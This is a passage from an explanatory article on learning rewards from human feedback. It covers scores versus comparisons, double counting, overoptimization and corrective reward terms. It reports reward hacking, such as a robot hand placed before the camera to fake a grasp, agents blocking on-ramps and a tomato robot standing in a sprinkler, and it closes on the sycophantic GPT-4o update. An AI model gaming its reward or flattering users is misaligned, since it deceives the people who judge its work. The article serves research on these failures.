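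In the racing game Enduro, however, the agent trained on the contractors' preferences outperformed a standard algorithm trained on the real score. The player has to overtake other cars, and an agent that starts with random moves rarely manages it, so it learns very little from the score. The contractors preferred clips that showed any progress toward overtaking, so their judgments acted as reward shaping.

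Christiano and colleagues also used comparisons to give an agent a different goal in Enduro. After the researchers themselves made about 1,300 comparisons, the agent learned to drive level with other cars for much of the time instead of passing them. People had thus used the same kind of answer both to guide an agent toward what the score already rewarded and to replace that goal. Developers later used this way of learning a reward to train chatbots.

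### What each kind of judgment leaves open

A score measures how good one behaviour is, but its meaning depends on who gives it and when. Suppose two owners agree that the vacuum's kitchen run is better than its hallway run. One scores the runs 9 and 7, and the other scores them 6 and 4. When the data are combined, the first owner's hallway score is higher than the second owner's kitchen score, which is the wrong order, although neither owner made a mistake. If the owners had compared the runs instead, both would have chosen the kitchen run. Comparisons also remove the effect of drift in a person's standards, provided the person judges both behaviours at about the same time.

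A comparison requires showing a person two behaviours and gives only their order. It carries at most one bit of information, while a rating with five grades can carry up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. White, Wu and colleagues add in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that a person comparing two bad clips can't report that both are bad. The agent may then learn to prefer the less bad behaviour, while its designer has no sign of how far that behaviour is from acceptable.

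A slider can combine human reward with preference comparisons. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people used a slider to show how strongly they preferred one robot path to another. The robot learned people's preferences better from the slider than from plain choices, both in simulation and in a user study, though users found plain choices slightly easier.

### A constant that comparisons cannot determine

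No number of comparisons between clips of equal length can determine whether a constant c should be added to the learned reward at every step. If both clips have k steps, the constant raises both totals by kc, so the difference between the totals stays the same, and so does the predicted choice. The undetermined constant matters when a designer adds the learned reward to the environment reward.

The agent's behaviour can still depend on c. Suppose a 3-step path and a 10-step path both end the episode, with undiscounted returns of 1.0 and 0.8.

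| Constant added per step | Return of 3-step path | Return of 10-step path | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 3 steps |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 3 steps |
| 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.0 | 3 steps |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 10 steps |

The choice reverses once c exceeds 0.2/7, or about 0.029. Suppose 1.0 and 0.8 are environment returns, and people judge all the clips they compare to be equally good. A reward model that predicts 0.1 for every step fits their answers perfectly. If the designer adds this prediction to R with a weight of 1, the agent switches to the longer path, although nobody expressed a preference for it. A negative constant has the opposite effect and can make the agent end an episode early, even by failing.

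The constant is harmless when every episode has the same length, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return. It is also harmless in a task that never ends. With discounting, a constant c is a potential difference, with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) in every state. The constant can change which policy is best when episodes can end at different times, because the final state would need that potential too, and policy invariance requires a final potential of zero.

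Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing variable-length episodes from their tasks. A simulated robot that fell over received a penalty and carried on, and the Atari agents received no signal when a life or a game ended. The researchers did this because the end of an episode gives an agent information about the goal, which they wanted it to learn only from people. A designer who uses their reward model in a task with variable-length episodes loses this protection.

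They also normalized the predicted rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed spread, noting that the rewards' position is "underdetermined by our learning problem". Normalization subtracts a constant that depends on the behaviour in the sample. If a vacuum that mostly wanders earns an average predicted reward of 0.5 per step, normalization subtracts 0.5. Once the vacuum improves and the average reaches 0.7, normalization subtracts 0.7. This change of 0.2 per step is far more than the 0.029 that reverses the choice between the two paths.

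Comparing whole paths can help. If people see both complete paths and prefer the shorter one, their answers are evidence for a constant c that satisfies 1.0 + 3c > 0.8 + 10c, which means c is below about 0.029.

Normalization doesn't determine how much weight the human term should have relative to R either. In the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of 1 between two clips means that people choose the one with the higher reward 73% of the time. The difference measures how reliably people choose, rather than how much they care. For example, an owner may always prefer that a robot vacuum stay out of the nursery, whether a baby is asleep inside or the rug has just been brushed. If the human term is used for guidance, the order of preferences may be enough, since R supplies the goal. If it is used to correct R, it has to outweigh R where R is wrong, so the designer needs comparisons that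 involve tradeoffs, such as between a clean nursery and a quiet one.

Scores determine the reward's additive constant only if zero is neutral for the trainer, as it is for the agent. On a scale from 0 to 10 it isn't, because a trainer who gives a 2 is usually criticizing the behavior, while a reward of 2 encourages it. Designers often subtract 5 from each score, which assumes that every trainer's neutral point is the middle of the scale.

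### Theory under biased ratings

The main argument for comparisons is that people make them more accurately than they give scores. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, worked out how much depends on that assumption for an agent that makes a single choice in each situation and learns from a fixed set of human judgments.

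The raters put actions in the right order on average but distort the differences between their rewards. In the main example, an action with true reward r gets an average rating of r². Rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 become 0.81 and 0.64, which are easy to tell apart, but rewards of 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.04 and 0.01. The smaller gap is harder to detect through noise, so the agent needs more ratings to tell those two actions apart.

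In the worst case for this example, the agent's shortfall from the best policy shrinks no faster than 1/n^(1/4), where n is the number of ratings, even if the data cover every action. With comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model without bias, the shortfall shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. At these rates, halving the shortfall takes 16 times as many ratings but only four times as many comparisons. When the data cover some actions poorly, a standard cautious algorithm may never reach the best policy from ratings.

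The advantage disappears when comparisons have the same bias. For a choice between two actions with biased rewards between 0 and 1, Ji, Wang and colleagues proved that

(ratings needed) / (comparisons needed) < 0.25σ²

where σ² measures the noise in the ratings. Ratings therefore need fewer samples whenever σ² is 4 or less. A value of 4 already corresponds to noise of about two points on a one-point scale, so in this setting ratings nearly always win.

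Part of the reason is that the model makes comparisons noisy too. If two rewards differ by at most 1, people in the model choose the better action at most 73% of the time, however obvious the choice. Real people would probably do better on easy pairs. The researchers infer from the practical success of comparison-based methods that people's comparisons are less biased than their ratings. That is plausible, but they don't measure it.

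### How consistent scores are

In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) measured how reliable people's scores are. They recruited 90 online workers to judge 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half the workers chose between "good" and "bad", and half gave a score from 0 to 10. The workers were not told that the second 100 clips repeated the first 100.

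| Measure | Good or bad | 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer both times | 76.3% | 25.2% |
| Within one point | – | 58.2% |
| Within two points | – | 77.7% |
| People whose answers changed significantly between sessions | 15 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Share of other raters from whom the average person differed significantly | 58.1% | 84.4% |

Someone answering at random would match their earlier answer 50% of the time with two options, and come within two points of it about 40% of the time on the longer scale. So the scores contain information, but they drift over time, and different people use the scale differently. Good-or-bad labels are also absolute judgments, so they share both problems, though to a lesser degree. Scoring took little or no extra effort, as both groups averaged between 29 and 30 minutes.

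The researchers then trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's judgments and ran each one ten times on the robot. Agents trained on raw scores, with 5 subtracted, did no better than those trained on good-or-bad labels. Agents trained on scores filtered by a method called STEADY earned on average 4.22 more than those trained on the labels, on a scale from −50 to 14. STEADY sorts each person's scores into a positive and a negative group as they arrive, and gives more weight to scores that clearly belong to their group. The test covered a single simple task, and the researchers had used the same data to help develop the filter.

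This study did not include comparisons between clips. It supports the claim that scores have the weaknesses comparisons are meant to avoid, but it also suggests that a designer can repair scores after collecting them.

### Direct tests of scores and comparisons

In an early direct test in simulation, Christiano and colleagues replaced comparisons with the true total reward of each clip. Comparisons still worked much better in the robot tasks, but neither method was consistently better in Atari. The true totals contained no human error, so such error cannot explain the difference in the robot tasks. The researchers suggest that exact totals were hard for a network to predict there because the rewards varied widely in size. In Atari, they had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, which removed most of that variation.

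In White and colleagues' method, a person sorts clips into a few grades, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". The method then places the boundaries between grades so that the model assigns each grade as often as the person did. A strict rater and a generous one therefore get different boundaries, which removes much of the problem of raters using the grades differently.

In simulation, the method beat preference comparisons on a walking task when it used five or six grades, and on a four-legged robot when it used two or three. More grades helped on the first task but hurt on the second, so a designer can't easily know the right number beforehand. Participants in a 20-person study gave about 14 ratings a minute but fewer than nine comparisons, and they found rating less demanding and less frustrating.

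*Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) reports another result in favour of scores. In simulated tests, learning from scores for whole episodes matched or beat a preference-comparison method that received more than three times as much feedback. In a small trial with real users, a robot learned to press a button from about 300 scores. Beside each new attempt, the interface showed four earlier ones with their scores, which users could revise. Users could therefore score partly by comparison, which should reduce drift in their scoring.

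The broadest test is by Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They simulated six kinds of feedback in ten tasks, which covered walking robots, a robot arm and highway driving:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons between two clips
- demonstrations
- corrections, which pair a flawed clip with a better one
- descriptions, which give a value to a whole group of similar situations
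- comparisons between two such groups

Each reward model learned from 10,000 examples of one kind of feedback. At least one other kind matched or beat comparisons in most tasks. The two kinds based on descriptions generally did best, though demonstrations did best in a swimming task. When the researchers added errors, reward models based on ratings and those based on comparisons drifted further from the true reward than those based on descriptions.

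Averaging the six reward models had mixed results. The combination matched the best single kind of feedback for one simulated runner, but did no better than the average single kind for a two-legged walker. Metz and colleagues note that selected combinations seemed to work better than all six together.

These simulations leave out the main reason to prefer comparisons, which is that some raters may be stricter than others or change their standards over time. The simulated ratings and comparisons came from the same true reward, with only random errors. The results show that scores can be as informative as comparisons if people give them consistently, but not whether people do. Descriptions of whole groups of situations may also be hard to collect from real people.

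Human ratings can also disagree with the environment reward for reasons other than error. In a study with eight people, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found that participants often gave different ratings to behaviours with nearly the same environment return. The paper takes this as a sign that people value things the environment reward leaves out. If so, the ratings would be useful for correcting that reward, but inconsistent scoring would produce the same pattern. Asking people to rate the same clips again, as in the button-pressing study, would help to distinguish these explanations.

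### Pref-GUIDE

A live trainer usually sees only one agent doing one thing at a time, so there is no second clip to compare. Ji and Chen's method, Pref-GUIDE, avoids this problem by turning the trainer's scores into comparisons afterwards. It uses the scores recorded from the 50 people who trained GUIDE agents to build a better stand-in for the trainer when the trainer is absent.

The first version, Pref-GUIDE Individual, takes ten consecutive scores, which cover five seconds, and compares every pair, giving 45 comparisons. It then moves the window forward by one score and repeats the process. It records a tie if two scores differ by less than 5% of the scale, which is 0.1 on GUIDE's scale from −1 to 1. Scores of 0.30, 0.36 and 0.55 therefore give one tie and two preferences for the third behaviour. If the trainer becomes stricter and later scores the same behaviours −0.10, −0.04 and 0.15,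 the results of the comparisons do not change.

At two scores a second, ten minutes of training yields about 1,200 scores, which form more than 10,000 different pairs. Converting the scores into pairs adds no information, but it discards the part of each score that is most likely to drift.

The second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, trains one reward model per human trainer, and every model votes on every pair of clips. If 35 models vote for the first clip, 10 for the second and 5 for neither, the label for the first is (35 + 2.5)/50, or 0.75. A final reward model learns from these labels, so a narrow majority counts for less than a wide one.

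Ji and Chen tested both versions on Bowling, a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek. After the live phase, agents trained for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the other two tasks. With the 15 people who scored best on cognitive tests, the individual version beat GUIDE in all three tasks. With all 50 participants, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. The voting version did best throughout, and in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek it also beat a detailed reward that experts wrote based on distances and explored area.

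Comparing the individual version with GUIDE is a cleaner test of converting scores, because both learn from one person at a time. The results suggest that conversion helps when the trainer is good but may not when the trainer is careless. The voting version's larger gains come partly from using 50 people's judgments, so a fair comparison would have pooled all 50 people's scores without converting them. The researchers also trained a single model on everyone's data, which worked better than voting in Bowling but worse in the other two tasks.

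Converting scores into comparisons also loses information. Comparisons within a five-second window show which moment was better than its neighbours, but not whether the whole stretch was good. They therefore again leave undetermined the constant added to the reward at each step, and the designer has to set it some other way if finding the treasure ends the episode.

### Which signal suits which situation

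Scores are more practical than comparisons for live teaching because the trainer can respond immediately to what the agent is doing. Pausing the agent to show two clips would interrupt the teaching and delay the response to a mistake. The designer can still convert the scores into local comparisons later.

Comparisons work better than human reward when people label recorded behaviour offline. Clips are easy to pair, and a worker can stop and return the next day with different standards without spoiling the data. If the designer plans to add the learned reward to R, some pairs should compare complete episodes of different lengths.

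For some tasks, the degree of quality matters in itself, such as how clean a floor is. The designer can then use a few well-described grades, or a slider for the strength of a preference, to judge when the agent is good enough.

With many raters, averaging raw scores mixes up their personal scales, so the designer should either use comparisons or fit each person's scale separately. Pooling comparisons works well if everyone wants the same thing, as the players in a treasure hunt presumably do. But if 40 of 50 owners want the nursery vacuumed and the other 10 have a baby asleep in it, pooling gives a label of 0.8 in favour of vacuuming. It would have been better to use those ten households' own comparisons in their homes.

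## How an added human reward can misstate the goal

An agent that trains on R + βĤ maximizes that sum, even if it differs from what the designer and trainer intended. Praise loops arise because approval is added up as if it were points. The sum can also go wrong in four other ways: the trainer may misjudge the behaviour, Ĥ may predict the trainer's feedback badly, β may be too large or too small, or R and βĤ may count the same thing twice. The fix depends on the cause, since more feedback can improve Ĥ but won't help a trainer who can't see the failure.

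### When a failure looks like success

In 2017, Christiano's team used people's judgments of video clips to train a robot to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) lists this among the best-known cases of an agent exploiting a learned reward. The reward model had learned what people approved of, which was the appearance of a grasp rather than a grasp itself. More clips from the same camera would only have reinforced the mistake, while a second camera or a touch sensor might have revealed it.

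Video hides other things besides depth, such as how hard a robot presses. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two of its authors watched clips of trained robots and rated how well each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with the task's own score at 0.78 for simple tabletop jobs such as pressing a button, but at only 0.36 for robots that assist a patient and 0.26 for humanoid robots. One robot that scratched a patient's itch scored well on the task's reward even though it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons at one point, enough to cause severe pain. Some of the task scores were also faulty, so the low correlations don't measure human error alone.

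### When the model meets behaviour it never saw

Ĥ is most reliable on the kinds of behaviour the trainer has judged. It overrates some other behaviours and underrates others, and an agent that looks for high predicted reward tends to choose the overrated ones. Suppose a set of unfamiliar behaviours are all worth 0, and Ĥ's errors on them follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction will be about 1.5 among ten such behaviours and about 3.2 among a thousand, so a more thorough search makes the problem worse.

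Researchers call the result overoptimization. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes two early examples. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, one agent learned to hit the ball back and forth in Pong instead of winning the point. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues froze a learned reward in three other Atari games and let agents keep training on it. The agents ended up with high predicted scores but low real scores.

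The usual remedy is to keep asking people about the agent's latest behaviour. That isn't possible once the trainer has left and a network provides the feedback instead, as in the second half of GUIDE's training.

### When the weight is wrong

The sum can favour the wrong behaviour even when the trainer judges well and Ĥ predicts the trainer well, as happened in the corridor with the sleeping baby when β fell below 2/3. The effective weight can also change while β stays the same, for example if the designer retrains Ĥ and its predictions come out on a larger scale.

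Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards for simulated traffic, a pandemic, diabetes treatment and an Atari game. Four of them included the right considerations but weighted them wrongly. Of these, only the one that penalized lane changes too lightly led to poor results under the intended reward. The other five measured the wrong quantity or measured it in too few places, and four of them led to poor results. A slightly wrong weight may therefore be less dangerous than a missing consideration, but nine hand-made examples can't establish that.

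### When both terms count the same thing

Trainers usually judge behaviour as a whole, which includes the part R already measures. Suppose the robot vacuum's owner wants crumbs picked up and the baby left undisturbed, and values a route at c − d, where c is crumbs and d is disturbance. R already equals c. If the owner's judgment is also c − d, the agent maximizes

c + β(c − d) = (1 + β)c − βd

With β at 1, crumbs count twice and disturbance once.

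| Route | Crumbs | Disturbance | Value to the owner | R plus the whole judgment | R plus the missing part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the nursery | 8 | 5 | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Around the nursery | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The owner prefers the route around the nursery, but the agent goes through the nursery unless β is above 4. This happens without any error of judgment, even if Ĥ is perfect.

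Double counting is harmless when there is nothing to trade off, as in Knox and Stone's cart pole task, where praise and points both rewarded the same goal. When there is a tradeoff, the designer can ask the trainer to judge only what R leaves out, though people may find that hard. The designer can also learn the human term as a correction, fitting it so that its sum with R matches people's judgments.

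### Hackable rewards

Skalse and colleagues gave a formal definition of when one reward can mislead an agent about another. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two rewards. The pair is hackable, for a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from one policy to the other improves the return under one reward and worsens it under the other.

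In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the written reward covers only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two, so the written reward is hackable relative to the owner's. If the written reward covers the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal can occur, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between.

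If the robot may act at random, however, the written reward can rank two policies in the wrong order. A policy that cleans the attic 60% of the time and otherwise cleans nothing averages 0.6 under both rewards. A policy that cleans only the kitchen earns 0 under the written reward and 1 under the owner's.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, across all policies, including random ones, two rewards avoid being hackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them rates all policies equal. The result also holds for nearly optimal policies alone and for nearly deterministic policies alone. But for a finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is always a reward that differs from the true one, distinguishes between some policies, and never reverses the true order.

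So R + βĤ is almost certainly hackable with respect to what people want, but optimizing a hackable reward can still turn out well. The reward for the attic and the bedroom is hackable, yet an agent that fully optimizes it cleans both rooms and earns 2 of the owner's 3 points. The definition also treats the two rewards alike, so it counts behaviour that scores badly on the written reward but would please people enormously. As an example of such behaviour, Skalse and colleagues mention solving climate change while learning to wash dishes, which they consider very unlikely. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that increasing the written reward never makes the outcome worse for people, but it doesn't show how likely training is to reach a bad policy or how bad that policy would be.

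### Rewards that work until an agent optimizes them

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to how designers encounter it. The definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

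Average speed, for example, is a sensible measure of traffic flow when people drive normally, but not when a program blocks the on-ramps to keep highway traffic fast. Human drivers almost never park on an on-ramp, so the data linking average speed to traffic flow contain hardly any examples of it.

Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in all five environments they tested. In one, a grid world, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, which makes every tomato look watered, much as the grasping robot's hand appeared to hold the object. In another, a language model trained on a small learned reward model, and a larger one served as the true reward.

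High accuracy on the trainer's past feedback therefore shows that the human-reward model Ĥ works for the behaviour the trainer observed, but it is only weak evidence that Ĥ will work if the agent's behaviour changes.

### Stronger agents and misstated rewards

In 2022, Pan and colleagues tested how the effects of a faulty reward change as agents become more capable. They trained neural networks of different sizes on their nine rewards, and in some cases also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. Five of the nine rewards led to a drop in true reward, and in four of those cases the drop came suddenly as the network grew. In the merging task, small networks learned to let their car join the highway, but larger ones held it on the ramp, a change that extrapolating from the small networks would not have predicted.

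The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the cases the researchers examined, so absurd rewards don't fully explain the problem. Some faulty rewards did no harm. In the Atari game Riverraid, the researchers rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks still scored more points because they survived longer and passed more checkpoints. A few agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

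In such studies, the researchers choose which reward to call "true", and the simulation can't show which reward is right. In their diabetes task, Pan and colleagues used the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward, taking the viewpoint of a patient with little money. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator with health as the true reward and cost as the proxy.

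Later work has confirmed the basic finding with newer methods. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested systems in which a language model writes a reward as program code, trains an agent on it, studies the results and revises the code. Of 67 humanoid policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written programs earned about as much by hopping backwards and by rocking in place. The exact figures mean little because there were only two raters, both of them authors, but hopping backwards is clearly not what the designers of a walking task wanted.

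### Rewards from trial and error

Most designers adjust a reward until the agent behaves well. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined eight papers on self-driving, and the researchers said they had designed the reward in every one by trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth and colleagues found that practitioners overfit their rewards by tuning the numbers until one learning algorithm with one set of settings did well. The resulting rewards suited that algorithm better than they described the task.

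The Hungry-Thirsty test task is a four-by-four grid with food and water in the corners. The agent should spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it can't eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Practitioners struggled to set the reward's weights even though there are only four.

Suppose a designer gives an agent 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.8 for being only hungry, and −1 for being both. These rewards rank the states sensibly, but an agent that stays at the water, always hungry because it never eats, averages about 0.6 per step. An agent that goes back and forth between food and water averages only about 0.5, because it spends part of each trip both hungry and thirsty. Booth and colleagues saw practitioners make this kind of mistake, judging each state by itself even though the agent maximizes total reward.

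Automating reward design hasn't made it much easier to form good intuitions about what works. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 ways of improving the automated process, and only four clearly helped.

### Human judgments as repairs

An added human term can also rescue a bad reward. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, start with whatever reward is available, r⁰, and learn a second term r′ from preference comparisons:

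r(s, a) = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a)

The system fits r′ so that the sum r⁰ + r′ predicts people's choices between clips, which avoids the double counting in the nursery example. If r⁰ already accounts for those choices, r′ adds little.

The starting rewards in their robot tasks were often crude, such as the distance between the robot's hand and the object. In two simulated tasks, agents trained on the starting reward alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, while agents with the learned term reached 100%. The learned term also overcame a starting reward that the researchers had multiplied by −1. Including a starting reward made the system more tolerant of wrong comparisons. With 10% of the comparisons wrong, the success rate in a button-pressing task was 99% with a hand-written starting reward and 16% for a method that learned from comparisons alone. With 15% wrong, the rates were 46% and 2%.

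Cao and colleagues use the hand-written reward to start the agent learning and people's preferences to define the goal, which reverses the two signals' roles in Knox and Stone's methods.

Cao and colleagues rescale r⁰ to a standard deviation of 1 and limit the correction, r′, to values between −1 and 1. If r⁰ overrates one action relative to another by more than 2 on that scale, r′ can't reverse the order. Nearly all the comparisons came from a program that knew the true reward. In a test with five volunteers, who gave 400 answers in total, the method again learned faster than learning from comparisons alone. But the screen also showed a total reward for each clip, so the answers weren't purely the volunteers' own judgments.

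Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues worked with rewards that produce bad behaviour, taken mostly from Pan and colleagues' environments. Their method also learns a correction, g, but it chooses its comparisons differently, pairing the current agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, which may be mediocre. If the agent is blocking an on-ramp, a comparison with ordinary driving directly exposes the fault.

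The method then minimizes a loss with three parts:

loss = L(R + g) + λ₁ × mean of [g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] + λ₂ × mean of g(τ₊)²

L is the usual preference loss, applied to the corrected reward, and g(τ) is the total correction along a trajectory τ. The λ₁ term covers pairs that R ranks correctly and discourages changes to the reward of either trajectory. The λ₂ term covers pairs that R ranks wrongly and discourages changes to the reward of the preferred trajectory, τ₊.

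Suppose R gives 8 to the route through the nursery and 4 to the route around it, but the owner prefers the second. The system could raise the 4 or lower the 8, and the λ₂ term makes it lower the 8. This matters when the preferred behaviour comes from a mediocre reference policy, because raising its reward would teach the agent to copy that policy. Without the two penalty terms, the corrected reward overrated the reference policy's poor actions, and training became less stable. The penalties also discourage adding an arbitrary constant to the reward, which comparisons alone would allow.

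In all four environments, the method matched or beat the alternatives, which included learning a reward from scratch and a version of Cao and colleagues' method. That version often became unstable, apparently because the bad reward never led the agent to behaviour worth comparing. Cao and colleagues' success with a reversed reward in a simple task may therefore not extend to harder tasks.

These results come from simulated preferences and three runs per environment, so they show that a correction can work when judgments reflect the true goal, but not how often people's judgments do so. A repaired reward can also fail with longer training, as in the diabetes task, where performance eventually got worse. The repaired rewards in the traffic and pandemic tasks held up.

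### Ranking whole trajectories

A designer can test a reward before training by checking whether it puts complete behaviours in the same order as a person would. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If there are no ties, it is

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

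The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. The paper's example is a driving reward that gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4, so it scores above a parked car, though most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Driving has a higher average reward than parking whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six, which is hard to notice from the three values alone.

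In one study, 11 practitioners chose between two rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. But the "expert" ranking they were trying to match came from the task's own score.

A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used a person's real preferences and a harder task, setting eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Agents landed on the pad 63% of the time with rewards from the six people who saw the coefficient, and 20% of the time with rewards from the five who didn't. The difference was statistically significant, but the samples are tiny. The 20% figure has a standard error of 20 points, which is what one complete success and four complete failures would give. The coefficient also saved little work, since people adjusted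 their weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

For a combined reward, the designer should score the sum, since a good R and a good Ĥ can add up to a bad total. In the double-counting table, the sum fails this test and each route's owner value passes. But the coefficient depends on which behaviours are in the set. If no clip shows a car parked on an on-ramp, a reward that encourages parking there can score a perfect 1. The designer therefore needs to repeat the ranking with behaviour from the trained agent.

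### Separate logs and new test conditions

Logging R and βĤ separately shows how much of an agent's reward comes from each. Some automated design systems already log the parts of a reward separately. Eureka, described in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, gives the language model a record of how each part of the reward, such as the part for reaching a button or the part for pressing it, changed during training.

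When the reward includes a human term, the reward log is most useful alongside fresh judgments from the trainer. If the total from Ĥ, the learned model of the trainer's reward, rises while fresh approval stays flat, the agent is probably exploiting the model. If Ĥ and fresh approval both rise while the environment reward R falls, the trainer may be correcting a bad reward, or may be fooled by behavior that only looks right, such as a robot hand that seems to grasp an object because it is between the object and the camera. These two cases look the same in the log.

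Faults in a reward may appear only when the agent is tested in new conditions. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argued that a written reward is only evidence of what its designer wants, and is good evidence only for the situations the designer had in mind. They proposed that an agent should act cautiously in other situations, such as on a type of terrain missing from training.

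Choosing the test conditions is difficult. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a simulated self-driving car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars, which a standard measure rated as easy. A designer who tested only on crowded roads would have missed this failure. Because people overfit rewards to algorithms, the tests should also include other algorithms and longer training. Someone also has to judge the results by a standard other than R + βĤ.

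### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition suggests a further precaution. If a proxy fails where the base policy rarely goes, the designer can penalize the agent for going there. They proved that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The quantity χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time. It is 0 if they visit the same states and actions equally often, and it grows quickly when the new policy spends time where the base policy rarely did.

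Suppose controlled cars spend 1% of their time stopped on a ramp under the base policy and 50% under the new one, and the policies are otherwise alike. Then χ² is about 24. If r is 0.8, the new policy must raise the proxy reward by almost three standard deviations before the formula guarantees any improvement in the true reward.

The table shows the median true reward over five runs. The fourth column gives the best result from several kinds and strengths of penalty.

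| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with a penalty | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty prevented the collapse in every task. In traffic and diabetes treatment, it also let the agent achieve more than 80% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought, but in the pandemic task it achieved only about a fifth. An agent that has to stay near a mediocre policy can't adopt a very different one, even where that would be better.

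The kind of penalty matters as well. Developers of language models usually penalize differences in the choice of action. In the diabetes task, that approach did no better than the base policy, because slightly smaller doses of insulin, repeated over time, took the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalizing differences in the states the agent reached worked much better. However, Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to pick the best penalty strength, which a designer outside a simulation can't do.

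Comparing an agent with a trusted policy after training is even less reliable. Pan and colleagues tested three detectors that flag a policy when its actions differ too much from a trusted one's. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, the detectors reached 89% on some tasks, but each scored below 60% on at least one. A large difference from the trusted policy can mean either that the agent has found a way to cheat or that it has become better at the task.

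## User approval as an extra reward for language models

Chatbot developers also add a reward for user approval, such as a thumbs-up, to a primary reward. The agent is a language model, a program that generates text. The state is the conversation so far, including the user's prompt, and the action is the whole reply. For a maths problem or a piece of code, the primary reward can come from checking the answer or running tests. Most other replies cannot be checked automatically, so developers score them with a reward model, usually trained on paid annotators' comparisons of replies using the Bradley-Terry model.

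Training often scores each reply separately, so a chatbot usually can't collect praise by repeating a loop of steps. But the primary reward is now often based on human judgment too, so a developer who adds user approval is combining two groups' opinions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, and that their judgments may not match what everyday users want. On this view, user approval corrects the annotators' reward. That seems reasonable for tone or level of detail, but less so for facts, because people who ask a question often can't tell whether the answer is true.

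### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published its explanation a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

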